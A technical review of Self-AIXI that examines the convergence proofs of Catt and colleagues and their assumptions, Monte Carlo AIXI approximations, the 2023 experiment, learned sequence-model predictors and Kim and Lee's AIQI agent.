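The first three theorems establish convergence in expectation, which makes a large shortfall improbable at any given late step but allows large shortfalls to keep recurring. For example, if an agent lapses at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently of its earlier lapses, the chance of a lapse goes to zero, but almost every run contains infinitely many lapses. Theorem 22 rules this out by establishing almost sure convergence, which means that in almost every run the shortfall eventually falls below any given size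 and stays there.

### The self-model catches up with the agent

The proof of Theorem 16 begins by applying to policies the argument that shows ξ learning the environment. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains π_S, then ζ dominates it. For every event $A$,

$$\xi^\zeta(A)\;\ge\;\omega(\pi_S)\,\xi^{\pi_S}(A)$$

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then implies that the predictions of ζ merge with the agent's behaviour. The total variation distance $D(\xi^{\pi_S},\xi^\zeta\mid h_{<t})$ goes to zero with probability one, and because it never exceeds 1, its expected value goes to zero as well. This result, Lemma 14 of the 2023 paper, covers only the histories that the agent produces.

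The next step is to bound what the agent gains, by its own estimate, from one more maximization. This gain is $\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)-V^\zeta_\xi(h)$, the value of choosing the best action now and following ζ afterwards, minus the value of following ζ from the start. Catt and colleagues bound it by first asserting that

$$V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h)=\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$$

This equation is wrong in general. The right side is the value of one maximizing action followed by the predicted behaviour, but π_S maximizes at every step. For example, a task might have two undiscounted rounds, each with a choice between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0. If ζ chooses at random in both rounds, following ζ has value 1, and taking the rewarded action once and then following ζ has value 1.5. Self-AIXI takes the rewarded action in both rounds and receives a total reward of 2.

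Policy improvement gives an inequality instead. Let $a^*$ be the action that π_S takes. Continuing with π_S after $a^*$ is worth at least as much as continuing with ζ, so

$$V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h)=Q^{\pi_S}_\xi(h,a^*)\;\ge\;Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a^*)=\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$$

The proof needs only an upper bound on the one-step gain, and the inequality points the right way:

$$0\;\le\;\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)-V^\zeta_\xi(h)\;\le\;V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h)-V^\zeta_\xi(h)\;\le\;D(\xi^{\pi_S},\xi^\zeta\mid h)$$

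In the two-round task, the first difference is 0.5 and the second is 1, so the error is harmless. For any β > 0, there is a time $t_0$ after which the average one-step gain stays below β.

### From one step to the whole future

An agent can stop finding one-step improvements without being optimal. If the one-step gain were zero at every history, ζ would satisfy the Bellman equation for the optimal value and so be optimal. But merging makes the gain small only on histories the agent produces, and the gain there depends on what ζ predicts after actions the agent does not take. If ζ wrongly predicts that the agent will act badly after such an action, the action looks worse than it is, so the agent has no reason to try it.

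Lemma 15 bridges this gap with the help of the sensible off-policy condition, "off-policy" referring to actions other than the agent's own. Write the self-model's shortfall from the optimal value as

$$\Delta(h)=V^*_\xi(h)-V^\zeta_\xi(h)$$

The optimal value is the maximum of $Q^*_\xi$, so the shortfall splits into two parts:

$$\Delta(h)=\Big[\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)-V^\zeta_\xi(h)\Big]+\Big[\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a)-\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)\Big]$$

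The first part is the one-step gain, which averages less than β after $t_0$. For the second, note that two maxima over the same actions can differ by no more than the largest difference for any single action. The immediate reward is the same in $Q^*_\xi$ and $Q^\zeta_\xi$ and cancels, which leaves only the discounted shortfall one step later:

$$\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a)-\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)\;\le\;\gamma\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)$$

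(Because of this cancellation, it does not matter here that the 2023 paper leaves the factor 1−γ out of its Bellman equation.)

The right side looks at whichever next action leads to the largest shortfall, whether or not the agent would take it. The off-policy condition ties this worst case to the action the agent really takes. It requires a number α with $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$ such that, from some time on,

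$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\xi\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid h_{<t}a)\,\Delta(h_{<t}ae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\xi\big[\Delta(h_{<t+1})\big]$$

Here $h_{<t+1}$ is the history after the agent's own action and the resulting percept. With this condition, the average shortfall at one step is bounded by the average shortfall at the next:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\xi[\Delta(h_{<t})]\;<\;\beta+\gamma(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\xi[\Delta(h_{<t+1})]$$

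Let δ be the supremum of the average shortfalls from $t_0$ onwards, that is, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Both averages are then at most δ, so $\delta\le\beta+\gamma(1+\alpha)\delta$, and rearranging gives

$$\delta\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

Since β can be arbitrarily small, the average shortfall of ζ goes to zero. The value of π_S lies between that of ζ and the optimum, so its average shortfall goes to zero too, which is Theorem 16.

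The requirement on α keeps the denominator positive. At γ = 0.9, α must be below 1/0.9 − 1, or about 0.11. With α = 0.05, the denominator is 1 − 0.945 = 0.055 and the bound is about 18β. With α = 0.10, the bound is 100β. A more patient agent needs a smaller α. At γ = 0.99, α must be below about 0.0101, and α = 0.005 gives a bound of about 198β.

Lemma 15, as printed, also concerns a single policy, which both generates the histories and has its value measured, whereas Theorem 16 applies it to histories from π_S and values of ζ. The derivation above doesn't need the two policies to be the same, so the lemma carries over, provided that the off-policy condition is also about the shortfall of ζ. Meulemans and colleagues state the condition in this form, with the self-model's value, when they adapt the theorem to agents that search several steps ahead. A condition on the value of π_S would not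 be enough, because merging bounds the gain from deviating once and then behaving as ζ predicts, but not the gain from deviating once and then behaving as π_S actually would.

### How much the off-policy condition demands

The shortfall after the worst action is always at least as large as the shortfall after the action taken, so the left side of the condition is never smaller than the average on the right. The condition allows the left side to be at most 11 percent larger at γ = 0.9, and about 1 percent larger at γ = 0.99. The self-model must therefore be almost as close to optimal after the worst possible next action as after the agent's usual one.

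This condition is stronger than convergence to AIXI requires. Suppose an agent always takes an action that earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and its self-model predicts this with certainty. Another action leads irreversibly to a room where the best policy would earn 0.5 per step, but the self-model predicts behaviour that earns 0.1. The agent behaves optimally by staying out of the room. The condition still fails, because the predicted behaviour falls short of the best policy by 0.4 after the bad action and by zero after the good one.

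When the condition does hold, its right side goes to zero by Theorem 16, so its left side must too. The self-model must then become nearly optimal after every action available at each step, including those the agent never tries. The agent collects no data on how it behaves after untried actions, so ζ's predictions there depend on its prior and on how well it generalizes from other situations.

Catt and colleagues called the condition plausible and conjectured that it holds for π_S except for some exotic environment classes. Wyeth and colleagues call it technical and slightly unnatural, and say that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policy class and environment class. Wyeth thinks it "essentially assumes the conclusion", which is slightly too strong, since the proof still has to show that the one-step gain vanishes. But the condition does assume most of the hard part, that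 the agent predicts itself well where it has no experience. Meulemans and colleagues have since disproved the conjecture for Solomonoff mixtures.

### Exploration in place of the condition

An obvious remedy for a lack of data about untried actions is to try them. Kim and Lee analyse a version of Self-AIXI that takes the maximizing action with probability 1−τ and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all available actions. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, each has a probability of at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$ at every step.

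Kim and Lee's proof starts from nearly the same inequality as Lemma 15. The agent's shortfall in the true environment is at most its one-step gain plus γ times the expected shortfall after the next action $a'$ for which the optimal action value and the agent's own differ most. Lemma 15 then averages over the agent's histories, so it needs the assumption that $a'$ is not much worse than the usual action. Kim and Lee instead reapply the inequality at the history after $a'$, then after the next such action, and so on for $L$ steps. No shortfall exceeds 1, so the remaining term is at most $\gamma^L$. At γ = 0.9, this falls below 0.01 after 44 steps.

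The remaining step is to show that the one-step gains are small along this hypothetical path, and it relies on random exploration. The agent follows any given sequence of $L$ actions with probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^L$, so a self-model that was badly wrong about the sequence would also be measurably wrong about the agent's future as a whole. Merging rules this out in the long run. The random actions themselves still cause errors, which by Kim and Lee's bounds add up to a long-run shortfall of at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.9, an agent that explores on one step in 200 ends up within 0.1 of the optimum.

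Kim and Lee still assume that μ is in $\mathcal{M}$ and the agent's policy is in $\mathcal{P}$, but they do not need the off-policy condition. Their conclusion is also stronger than Theorem 18, since it holds almost surely and concerns the optimal value in the true environment. However, the agent never stops exploring, so it runs into traps that a cautious AIXI might have avoided. The theorem does not include this loss, because the optimal value is measured from the agent's situation at the time, even if it is already in a trap. The result therefore shows that a different agent, with a known and adjustable amount of random behaviour, meets a different standard. It does not establish the 2023 claim that Self-AIXI comes to perform like AIXI.

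### From the mixture to the true environment

Theorem 16 averages over histories in which ξ supplies the percepts, but an agent lives in one environment. Lemma 17 closes this gap with dominance. The average under ξ is a weighted sum of averages, one for each candidate environment:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\xi[X]=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\nu[X]$$

Let $X$ be the shortfall of Self-AIXI from the optimal value under ξ. It is never negative, so no term in the sum can offset another, and the term for μ is at most the whole:

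$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\mu[X]\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\xi[X]$$

Because the prior weight of μ is a fixed positive number, the left side goes to zero if the right side does, and Theorem 18 follows. The proof uses Theorem 16, so it also requires the off-policy condition, although Catt and colleagues do not repeat that condition when they state Theorem 18.

The factor $1/w(\mu)$ can be small or extremely large. Suppose the average shortfall in the true environment must be below 0.05, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05. If μ has prior weight ½, the shortfall under ξ must be below 0.025, which the bound guarantees when β is below about 0.0014. If μ needs a 100-bit program and has weight $2^{-100}$, the same guarantee requires β below about $2\times10^{-33}$.

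Theorem 21 requires one more exchange, from values under ξ to values in μ. Lemma 20 splits the difference between the two agents' true values into three:

$$|V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu-V^{\pi_S}_\mu|\;\le\;|V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\xi|+|V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\xi-V^{\pi_S}_\xi|+|V^{\pi_S}_\xi-V^{\pi_S}_\mu|$$

Theorem 18 shows that the middle term vanishes. The last term vanishes because ξ learns to predict what happens when Self-AIXI acts. The first term is ξ's error in predicting what would happen if AIXI acted, given a history that AIXI did not produce. The proof does not bound this error, so Catt and colleagues assume that it converges to zero: $D(\mu^{\pi^*_\xi},\xi^{\pi^*_\xi}\mid h_{<t})\to0$ with $\mu^{\pi_S}$-probability one.

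A variant of the earlier lever example shows why the extra assumption is needed. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 every time. A single pull of the right lever leads either to a reward of 1 on every step from then on or to no reward ever again, and ξ gives these two possibilities equal weight. Both levers are therefore worth 0.5 under ξ. Suppose that Self-AIXI breaks the tie by always pulling left and AIXI by pulling right, and that the right lever in fact leads to the reward of 1. On every history of left pulls, the two agents have the same value under ξ, so the conclusion of Theorem 18 holds. In the true environment, however, AIXI would receive twice as much reward. The extra assumption fails here because Self-AIXI never gathers evidence about the right lever, so ξ keeps giving the two possibilities equal weight.

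### Reaching the true optimum

Theorem 22 takes another route and uses neither Lemma 15 nor the off-policy condition. It adapts Hutter's 2002 self-optimizing proof, which compares the agent with policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$ that approach the optimum in every environment of the class, $\pi_t$ being the standard at step $t$. That proof uses the fact that AIXI's value under ξ is at least as high as theirs. Self-AIXI has no such guarantee, so Catt and colleagues assume one for the self-model:

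$$V^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t})\;\ge\;V^{\pi_t}_\xi(h_{<t})-\epsilon_t\quad\text{for all }t\text{ and }h_{<t},\text{ with }\epsilon_t\to0$$

As in Hutter's proof, the weighted shortfall in μ is at most the average over all candidate environments. Replacing π_S with ζ can only increase that average, because π_S is never worse than ζ under ξ. Replacing ζ with $\pi_t$ costs at most $\epsilon_t$. Altogether,

$$w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\big(V^*_\mu-V^{\pi_S}_\mu\big)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\big(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_t}_\nu\big)+\epsilon_t$$

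with all values taken at $h_{<t}$. The right side goes to zero by assumption and the posterior weight of μ does not, so the shortfall in μ must.

The assumption about ζ is hard to justify independently. When the agent has produced the history and $\mathcal{P}$ contains its policy, the value of ζ approaches the value of π_S. Requiring ζ to match the good policies then amounts to requiring that Self-AIXI already match them, at least by ξ's estimate. Theorem 22 still shows that good performance by ξ's estimate leads to good performance in μ, but it does not show why Self-AIXI would perform well by that estimate.

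When another actor produced the history, the assumption can fail, since ζ then learns to predict that actor. Kim and Lee use such a case to prove that their agent, which predicts its future rewards directly, lacks the self-optimizing property. Each episode in their environment lasts a fixed number of steps. Choosing action 1 at every step earns a reward of 1 at the end, starting with action 1 and later switching earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns a small reward, say 0.3. When the other actor starts with action 1, it repeats it to the end only 15 percent of the time. An agent that learns from this record values action 1 at 0.15, so it avoids it and gets 0.3, although it could earn 1 by repeating action 1. Self-AIXI would make the same mistake once ζ had learned to predict that actor.

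Catt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found interesting classes $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{P}$ for which the conditions of Theorem 22 all hold. The theorem also cannot guarantee optimality across very broad classes. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 result of Tor Lattimore and Hutter that, in the general setting, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, comes within less than 1/4 of the optimum almost surely in every environment. This result also applies to Self-AIXI with a fixed rule for breaking ties, since that makes it deterministic.

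### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | Theorems | What it does in the proof | Status in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true environment μ | 18, 21, 22 | Lets ξ learn μ and carries results from ξ to μ | Assumed; weak if $\mathcal{M}$ is large |
| $\mathcal{P}$ contains π_S | 16, 18, 21 | Makes ζ merge with the agent's behaviour | Unproved; the paper gives no such class |
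| Sensible off-policy condition | 16, 18, 21 | Extends near-optimality from one step to the whole future | Unproved; conjectured |
| ξ becomes accurate about what AIXI would experience | 21 | Turns AIXI's value under ξ into its value in μ | Unproved |
| Some sequence of policies approaches the optimum in every environment of $\mathcal{M}$ | 22 | Provides the standard for comparison | Known for some classes, but perhaps for none of note with constant γ |
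| ζ is nearly as good under ξ as those policies | 22 | Replaces the Bayes-optimality in Hutter's proof | Unproved; no interesting example known |

The assumption that π_S belongs to $\mathcal{P}$ has gained the most support since then, because Wyeth and colleagues constructed suitable policy classes in 2025. Catt and colleagues also suggested that exact membership might be unnecessary, and that Self-AIXI would still perform well if $\mathcal{P}$ contained a policy close to the optimal one, but they left the analysis to later work.

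### Why no convergence rate follows

All four theorems describe a limit, and none gives a number of steps after which Self-AIXI performs within some margin of AIXI. The merging theorem gives no convergence rate, so $t_0$ cannot be calculated from β. The off-policy condition only has to hold eventually, which adds another unspecified time.

A self-model can converge very late even if it has only two candidates. Suppose ζ gives them equal weight, and one always pulls the left lever while the other pulls left until step one million and right from then on. If the second describes the agent, ζ predicts the first 999,999 actions with certainty, but its weights don't change because both candidates agree on those actions. At step one million, ζ gives the agent's actual choice a probability of only ½. The total variation distance between predicted and actual behaviour over the whole future therefore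 stays at ½ until that step, then drops to zero. Making the switch later can delay this drop for any number of steps.

Dominance does limit the total error. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and its expected total over all of ζ's next-action predictions is at most $\ln(1/\omega(\pi_S))$. For a policy with prior weight $2^{-100}$, this bound is about 69 over an infinite future. But the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur, and a few badly timed ones are enough to spoil the agent's decisions at those moments.

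The environment mixture can also converge slowly. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), it probably converges reasonably fast if the horizon grows slowly, but the paper gives no proof.

Exploration does not give a convergence rate either, and it makes the constants worse. With two actions and τ = 0.005, the guaranteed probability of a given sequence of ten actions is $0.0025^{10}$, about $10^{-26}$. Kim and Lee's bound is not useful for that sequence until the overall error of ζ and ξ has fallen to a comparable size.

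## The case for easier approximation and the 2023 experiment

The convergence theorems give no rate, so they don't show that Self-AIXI is easier to approximate than AIXI. Catt and colleagues argue for that in a short remark. Self-AIXI needs only the value of continuing with its current self-model ζ, which is typically easier to estimate than the optimal value. The remark is correct, and the reduction in computation can be enormous, but only if sampling replaces exact calculation.

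### Why sampling helps

If an agent has 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, each step it looks ahead multiplies the number of possible futures by 4 × 16 = 64. An expectimax tree 10 steps deep therefore has $64^{10}$ leaves, or about $10^{18}$. A computer that handled a billion leaves per second would need about 36 years to make one decision.

The value Self-AIXI needs is an average over futures, and a program can estimate an average from a sample. To evaluate an action $a$, it draws a percept from ξ, then an action from ζ, then another percept, and so on to the tenth step, and adds up the rewards. With $G_i$ for the return of the $i$-th such continuation, the estimate from $n$ of them is

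$$\hat Q(h,a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i$$

Each $G_i$ has expectation $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$, so the estimate is unbiased. If returns lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is at most 0.5 and the standard error of the estimate is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 continuations for each action, this bound is 0.005, and the decision takes 4 × 10,000 × 10 = 400,000 simulated steps. Looking 20 steps ahead instead of 10 would double the number of simulated steps, while the expectimax tree would grow to about $10^{36}$ leaves.

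The same shortcut does not work for optimal values because their maxima are nested. Before a program can average over what follows a later action, it has to find the best one, and that takes a separate set of estimates at every node. Even if it sampled only two percepts after each action, the tree would have $8^{10}$ leaves, about a billion.

Those few samples would also bias the result upwards. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both are worth 0.5. With one sample of each, the larger is 1 three times out of four, so the estimated maximum averages 0.75. With 100 samples of each, the average is still about 0.53. In a nested calculation, each level's overestimate carries into the level above. Self-AIXI also picks the highest of several noisy estimates, but only once, to choose its action, so the error does not build up.

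Without sampling, the advantage mostly disappears, because calculating $Q^\zeta_\xi$ exactly by enumeration still requires summing over all $64^{10}$ futures. Sampling also estimates a less useful quantity. Expectimax finds good later actions, while sampling from ζ only evaluates the later actions that ζ predicts, which may be poor early on. Self-AIXI therefore needs less computation per decision but behaves worse at first.

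No computer can sample from the universal mixtures either, so Self-AIXI is also incomputable, as Catt and colleagues acknowledge. The mixtures become computable with a smaller class of candidates, but the naive method runs every candidate and updates its weight at each step. A practical agent needs a class that is large enough to be useful and a fast way to average over it.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

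In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI. They replaced expectimax with Monte Carlo tree search, and the universal mixture with context tree weighting.

Tree search explores the more promising parts of the expectimax tree. Each simulation starts at the current history and moves down through the part of the tree built so far. At each history $h$ on the way, it takes the action that maximizes

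$$\bar V(ha)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\bar V(ha)$ is the action's average return in earlier simulations, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $T$ counts visits, and $C$ sets the amount of exploration. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a node and continues to the horizon with a simple rollout policy, which by default picks actions uniformly at random. The search then uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.

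Because the search visits good actions most often, the averages move towards the values of the best actions. With unlimited simulations, they converge to the expectimax values, and the rollout policy no longer affects them. With a few hundred simulations, the tree covers only the first few steps, and the rollouts simulate the remaining steps. A program can also keep the part of the tree below the action it took and the percept it received, which avoids some of the waste that Catt and colleagues attribute to planning.

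Context tree weighting predicts a sequence of bits from the bits just before. Its candidates are prediction suffix trees, each of which specifies how far back to look in each situation. For every context it distinguishes, a candidate estimates the probability of a 1 from the $a$ zeros and $b$ ones that have followed that context so far:

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

The number of candidates grows doubly exponentially with the maximum depth $D$, but a recursion averages over all of them in time proportional to $D$ for each bit. With $K_n$ for the probability that this estimator gives to all the bits seen in context $n$, the mixture probability at that context is

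$$P_n=\tfrac12K_n+\tfrac12P_{n0}P_{n1}$$

Half the prior weight goes to ignoring earlier bits, and half to looking one bit further back, which splits the context $n$ into $n0$ and $n1$. At the maximum depth, $P_n=K_n$. At the root, $P_n$ is exactly the Bayesian mixture over all the trees, with a prior that favours small ones.

For example, suppose the maximum depth is 1 and the bits 1, 0, 1, 0 follow an initial 0. The candidate that uses no context gives these four bits a probability of 3/128. The candidate that uses the previous bit as context gives them 9/64, six times as much, because 1 always follows 0 and 0 always follows 1 in this sequence. The two candidates started with equal weights, so the second now has weight 6/7. The probability that the next bit is 1 is 1/2 under the first candidate, 5/6 under the second, and 11/14, or about 0.79, under the mixture.

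Veness and colleagues used this method as an environment model by encoding actions, observations and rewards as bits. The trees learn to predict the percept bits and use the action bits only as context. A self-model instead needs trees that learn to predict the action bits, with the percept bits as context. In both cases, the method fails if the relevant pattern does not fit in a tree of limited depth. Veness and colleagues did not expect it to handle real images or sound.

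They also ran a comparison directly relevant to Self-AIXI, 13 years before Catt and colleagues defined it. The comparison replaced tree search with a one-step planner. For each available action, the planner simulates many futures in which all later actions are random, then takes the action with the highest average return. This is Self-AIXI's decision rule with a self-model that always predicts random behaviour and never learns.

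The one-step planner scored within 0.05 of tree search in seven of eight domains. In Tiger, it scored 1.11 per step and tree search scored 1.12. The agent in Tiger faces two doors and receives a reward of 10 for opening the one that hides gold and −100 for opening the one that hides a tiger. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85 percent of the time. In the eighth domain, Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while seated and must stand up before opening a door, and the gold is worth 30. Tree search scored 3.97 in this domain and the one-step planner scored −0.97.

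The likely reason is that in Tiger the agent can open a door as its next action, and it chooses that action well. In Extended Tiger it has to stand first. A planner that expects to act randomly after standing expects to open the wrong door half the time, for an average reward of (30 − 100)/2 = −35. The planner's score is about what an agent gets by sitting and listening forever.

A learned self-model could plausibly fix this. Suppose random exploration makes the agent stand up after it has listened for a while. Opening the right door is then a one-step decision, so the agent gets it right. After a few such episodes, ζ predicts that the agent will choose correctly, so standing up looks worthwhile. Extended Tiger would be a good test of Self-AIXI's central idea, but the 2023 experiment did not include it.

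### The 2023 experiment

Catt and colleagues started from Monte Carlo AIXI (MC-AIXI) and changed only the rollouts. MC-AIXI, their baseline, chose rollout actions uniformly at random. Their new agent, MC-Self-AIXI, used a second context tree model to predict the decisions of the tree search, and drew rollout actions from those predictions. Veness and colleagues had already tried nearly the same thing in preliminary experiments in 2010. They reported a clear improvement in the Cheese Maze domain and similar behaviour in the others they tested.

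The 2023 experiment used five small domains:

- In Cheese Maze, a mouse sees only the walls around its current cell. It loses 1 for each move and 10 for hitting a wall, and gains 10 for finding the cheese.
- Tiger is the original version with two doors.
- In 4×4 Grid, the agent gets no information about its position. It earns 1 for reaching a corner, and then restarts from a random cell.
- In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, the opponent plays rock again after winning with rock, and otherwise plays at random.
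- Kuhn Poker is a betting game with three cards.

Each agent ran once in each domain for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per step and a search horizon of 2 to 12 steps. At step $t$ it took a random action with probability $0.2\times0.999^t$, which falls below 1 percent after about 3,000 steps. The final scores are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps. The last column gives the scores that Veness and colleagues obtained in 2010 with enough experience and search to play near-optimally.

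| Domain | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI | Near-optimal (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 | 0.06 |

The Kuhn Poker scores are on different scales, since the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18. The 2023 figures probably include an offset of 2 to keep the encoded rewards from being negative. If so, both agents were losing slightly.

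Catt and colleagues report an advantage for the self-model in the first three domains and no significant difference in the other two. Chance within a run cannot explain the large gaps. In 4×4 Grid, for example, 0.24 means about 480 rewards in 2,000 steps, against almost none for the baseline. But runs can also differ from one another, for example if one agent finds the cheese early by chance and learns from it. Each agent had only one run and the results have no error bars, so readers cannot tell how often the result would repeat.

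The baseline's failure in Cheese Maze also needs explaining. In 2010, the same kind of agent played this domain near-optimally after 2,500 steps of experience, with 500 simulations per decision and the same horizon and context depth. In 2023, the baseline had four times as much experience but scored −1.0, the score for wandering the maze without ever finding the cheese.

An obvious difference is the amount of exploration. The 2010 schedule implies about 2,200 random actions in those first 2,500 steps, while the 2023 schedule implies about 200 in the whole run. The baseline may therefore have failed because it never learned the maze. Learned rollouts may have helped mainly by leading the agent to better data. That would still be a benefit, but a different one from making values easier to estimate.

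More importantly, both agents used tree search. MC-Self-AIXI still compares later actions and favours the best ones inside its tree, and relies on the self-model only beyond the tree. This makes it closer to MuZero, or to an agent that plans several steps before relying on its self-model, than to Self-AIXI. The experiment is therefore evidence that learned rollouts can improve tree search with a small budget, but it did not test whether an agent can do without the search.

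Self-AIXI can also take more computing time for the same number of simulations, since its self-model has to predict the rollout actions. In 4×4 Grid, where a percept and an action each take two bits, this could roughly double the prediction work in a rollout. In Cheese Maze, with nine percept bits and two action bits, it would add about a fifth. Catt and colleagues do not report running times.

### Sequence models in place of the mixtures

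For more capable agents, Catt and colleagues propose approximating ζ and ξ with large sequence models, such as language models. These models already predict very well, and Self-AIXI gives a way to turn prediction into goal-directed action. But simulating 400,000 steps per decision would require roughly 800,000 predictions of actions and percepts. Using 100 continuations per action would reduce this to about 8,000 predictions and raise the maximum standard error to 0.05.

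Catt and colleagues also warn that their guarantees no longer hold if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian one. This is true of the theorems as stated, but some of the reasoning behind them still applies. Whichever two predictors the agent uses, it does at least as well as its self-model predicts, according to the environment model's estimate. However, that estimate may not match the real environment.

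That link depended on dominance, but a weaker condition is enough. Let $\hat\xi$ be a trained model and η its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayesian mixture ξ, summed over the whole future. If η is finite, every event with probability zero under $\hat\xi$ also has probability zero under ξ, and therefore under μ. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires only this, so the predictions of $\hat\xi$ still merge with those of μ on the histories that the agent's policy produces.

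However, no computer program can meet this condition for a universal mixture. Suwandi (2026) proved in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that no single computable predictor keeps the divergence bounded over all horizons if the mixture contains every computable deterministic sequence. A limited context window adds a further gap that training cannot close, because the model cannot use earlier input that has left the window.

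Over a finite horizon a small gap is possible, but a small average error can hide a large error in a rare environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) bounds the prediction error separately for each environment when the predictor only observes. Suwandi extends this to an agent whose actions influence what it sees. Let κ be the largest factor by which the agent visits some history and action more often than the policy that generated the training data. The expected total squared prediction error in the true environment is then at most

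$$2\ln2\,\Big(\log_2\frac1{w(\mu)}+\frac{\kappa\,\eta}{w(\mu)}\Big)$$

With exact Bayesian prediction, η is zero and only the first term remains. For an environment with prior weight $2^{-20}$, that term is 20. If η is 0.01 bits and the agent behaves exactly as in training, so that κ = 1, the second term is about 10,500. Since the squared error at one step cannot exceed 2, the bound is then trivial for runs shorter than about 7,300 steps. Suwandi also proved that the bound cannot be much improved in general, because for infinitely many computable environments, some approximation within the allowed gap has an error of this order.

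Planning makes the problem worse because it favors actions whose rewards the model overestimates. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent takes a sequence of actions, each 0 or 1, and receives a single reward at the end. The expected reward is ¼ for the sequence of all zeros and ½ for every other sequence. The model is correct except that it predicts ¾ for all zeros. If the training data come from random actions and the sequence has 20 steps, this mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to η. But a planner that uses the model chooses all zeros and gets an expected reward of ¼ instead of ½.

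Self-AIXI is less exposed to this danger, which is perhaps the best argument for combining it with learned models. If ζ matches the policy behind the training data, Self-AIXI evaluates an action by departing from that policy once and then returning to it, so κ is at most 1 divided by the action's probability in training. In the example that is 2, whereas for the full series of zeros it is $2^{20}$, about a million. At the first step, the mistake raises the estimated value of a 0 by only $0.5\times2^{-19}$, which is less than a millionth and far too small to detect by sampling. The protection is incomplete, because an agent with exact values would still prefer the 0 at every step and so choose the full series of zeros.

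Suwandi's results also allow some positive guarantees. Suppose that, under ξ, a policy has a 1 percent chance of reaching a situation that it visits more than 100 times as often as the training policy does, and that η is 0.0001 bits. If returns are between 0 and 1, the policy's value under the learned model is within 0.07 of its value under ξ. The bound applies to any policy, including ζ, but it requires knowing how well the training data cover the relevant situations, which is hard to establish for a large model trained on text. Suwandi notes that predicting actions accurately does not limit the error in predicted percepts, so it cannot substitute for knowing the coverage.

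### Predicting returns directly

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), avoids simulation altogether by using a Bayesian mixture to predict the return that will follow each available action. With four actions, it needs four predictions per decision. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, and otherwise explores at random. Kim and Lee describe AIQI as the first model-free agent (one without an environment model) proven to be near-optimal in the long run in general environments.

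The main technical difficulty is that the agent has to wait $H$ steps to learn whether it predicted an $H$-step return correctly. AIQI therefore rotates through $N$ separate predictors, with $N$ at least $H$. The predictor for step $t$ was last used at step $t-N$, and by step $t$ the agent knows the return from that earlier step.

The agent's shortfall from the optimal value is guaranteed to eventually stay below any chosen ε if the parameters are strict enough. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, Kim and Lee's conditions require returns over 66 steps, rounded to 1,000 levels, a random action about once in 1,000 steps, and 104 predictors. Each predictor receives one new return every 104 steps, or fewer than 100 in a run of 10,000 steps. Self-AIXI's two models can learn from every step, so AIQI learns more slowly, though it needs less computation.

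Self-prediction remains even after both explicit models are removed. The return after an action depends on what the agent does next, so AIQI's candidates must include a correct prediction of the returns from its own behaviour. This is another grain-of-truth condition, with the same circularity as requiring $\mathcal{P}$ to contain π_S.

Kim and Lee also tested a version of AIQI that uses context tree weighting. They compared it with Monte Carlo AIXI on Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, Kuhn Poker and 4×4 Grid, with eight runs in each. Given the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward in all three domains. It could take many more steps in that time, and its runs lasted 100,000 steps compared with 10,000 for Monte Carlo AIXI.

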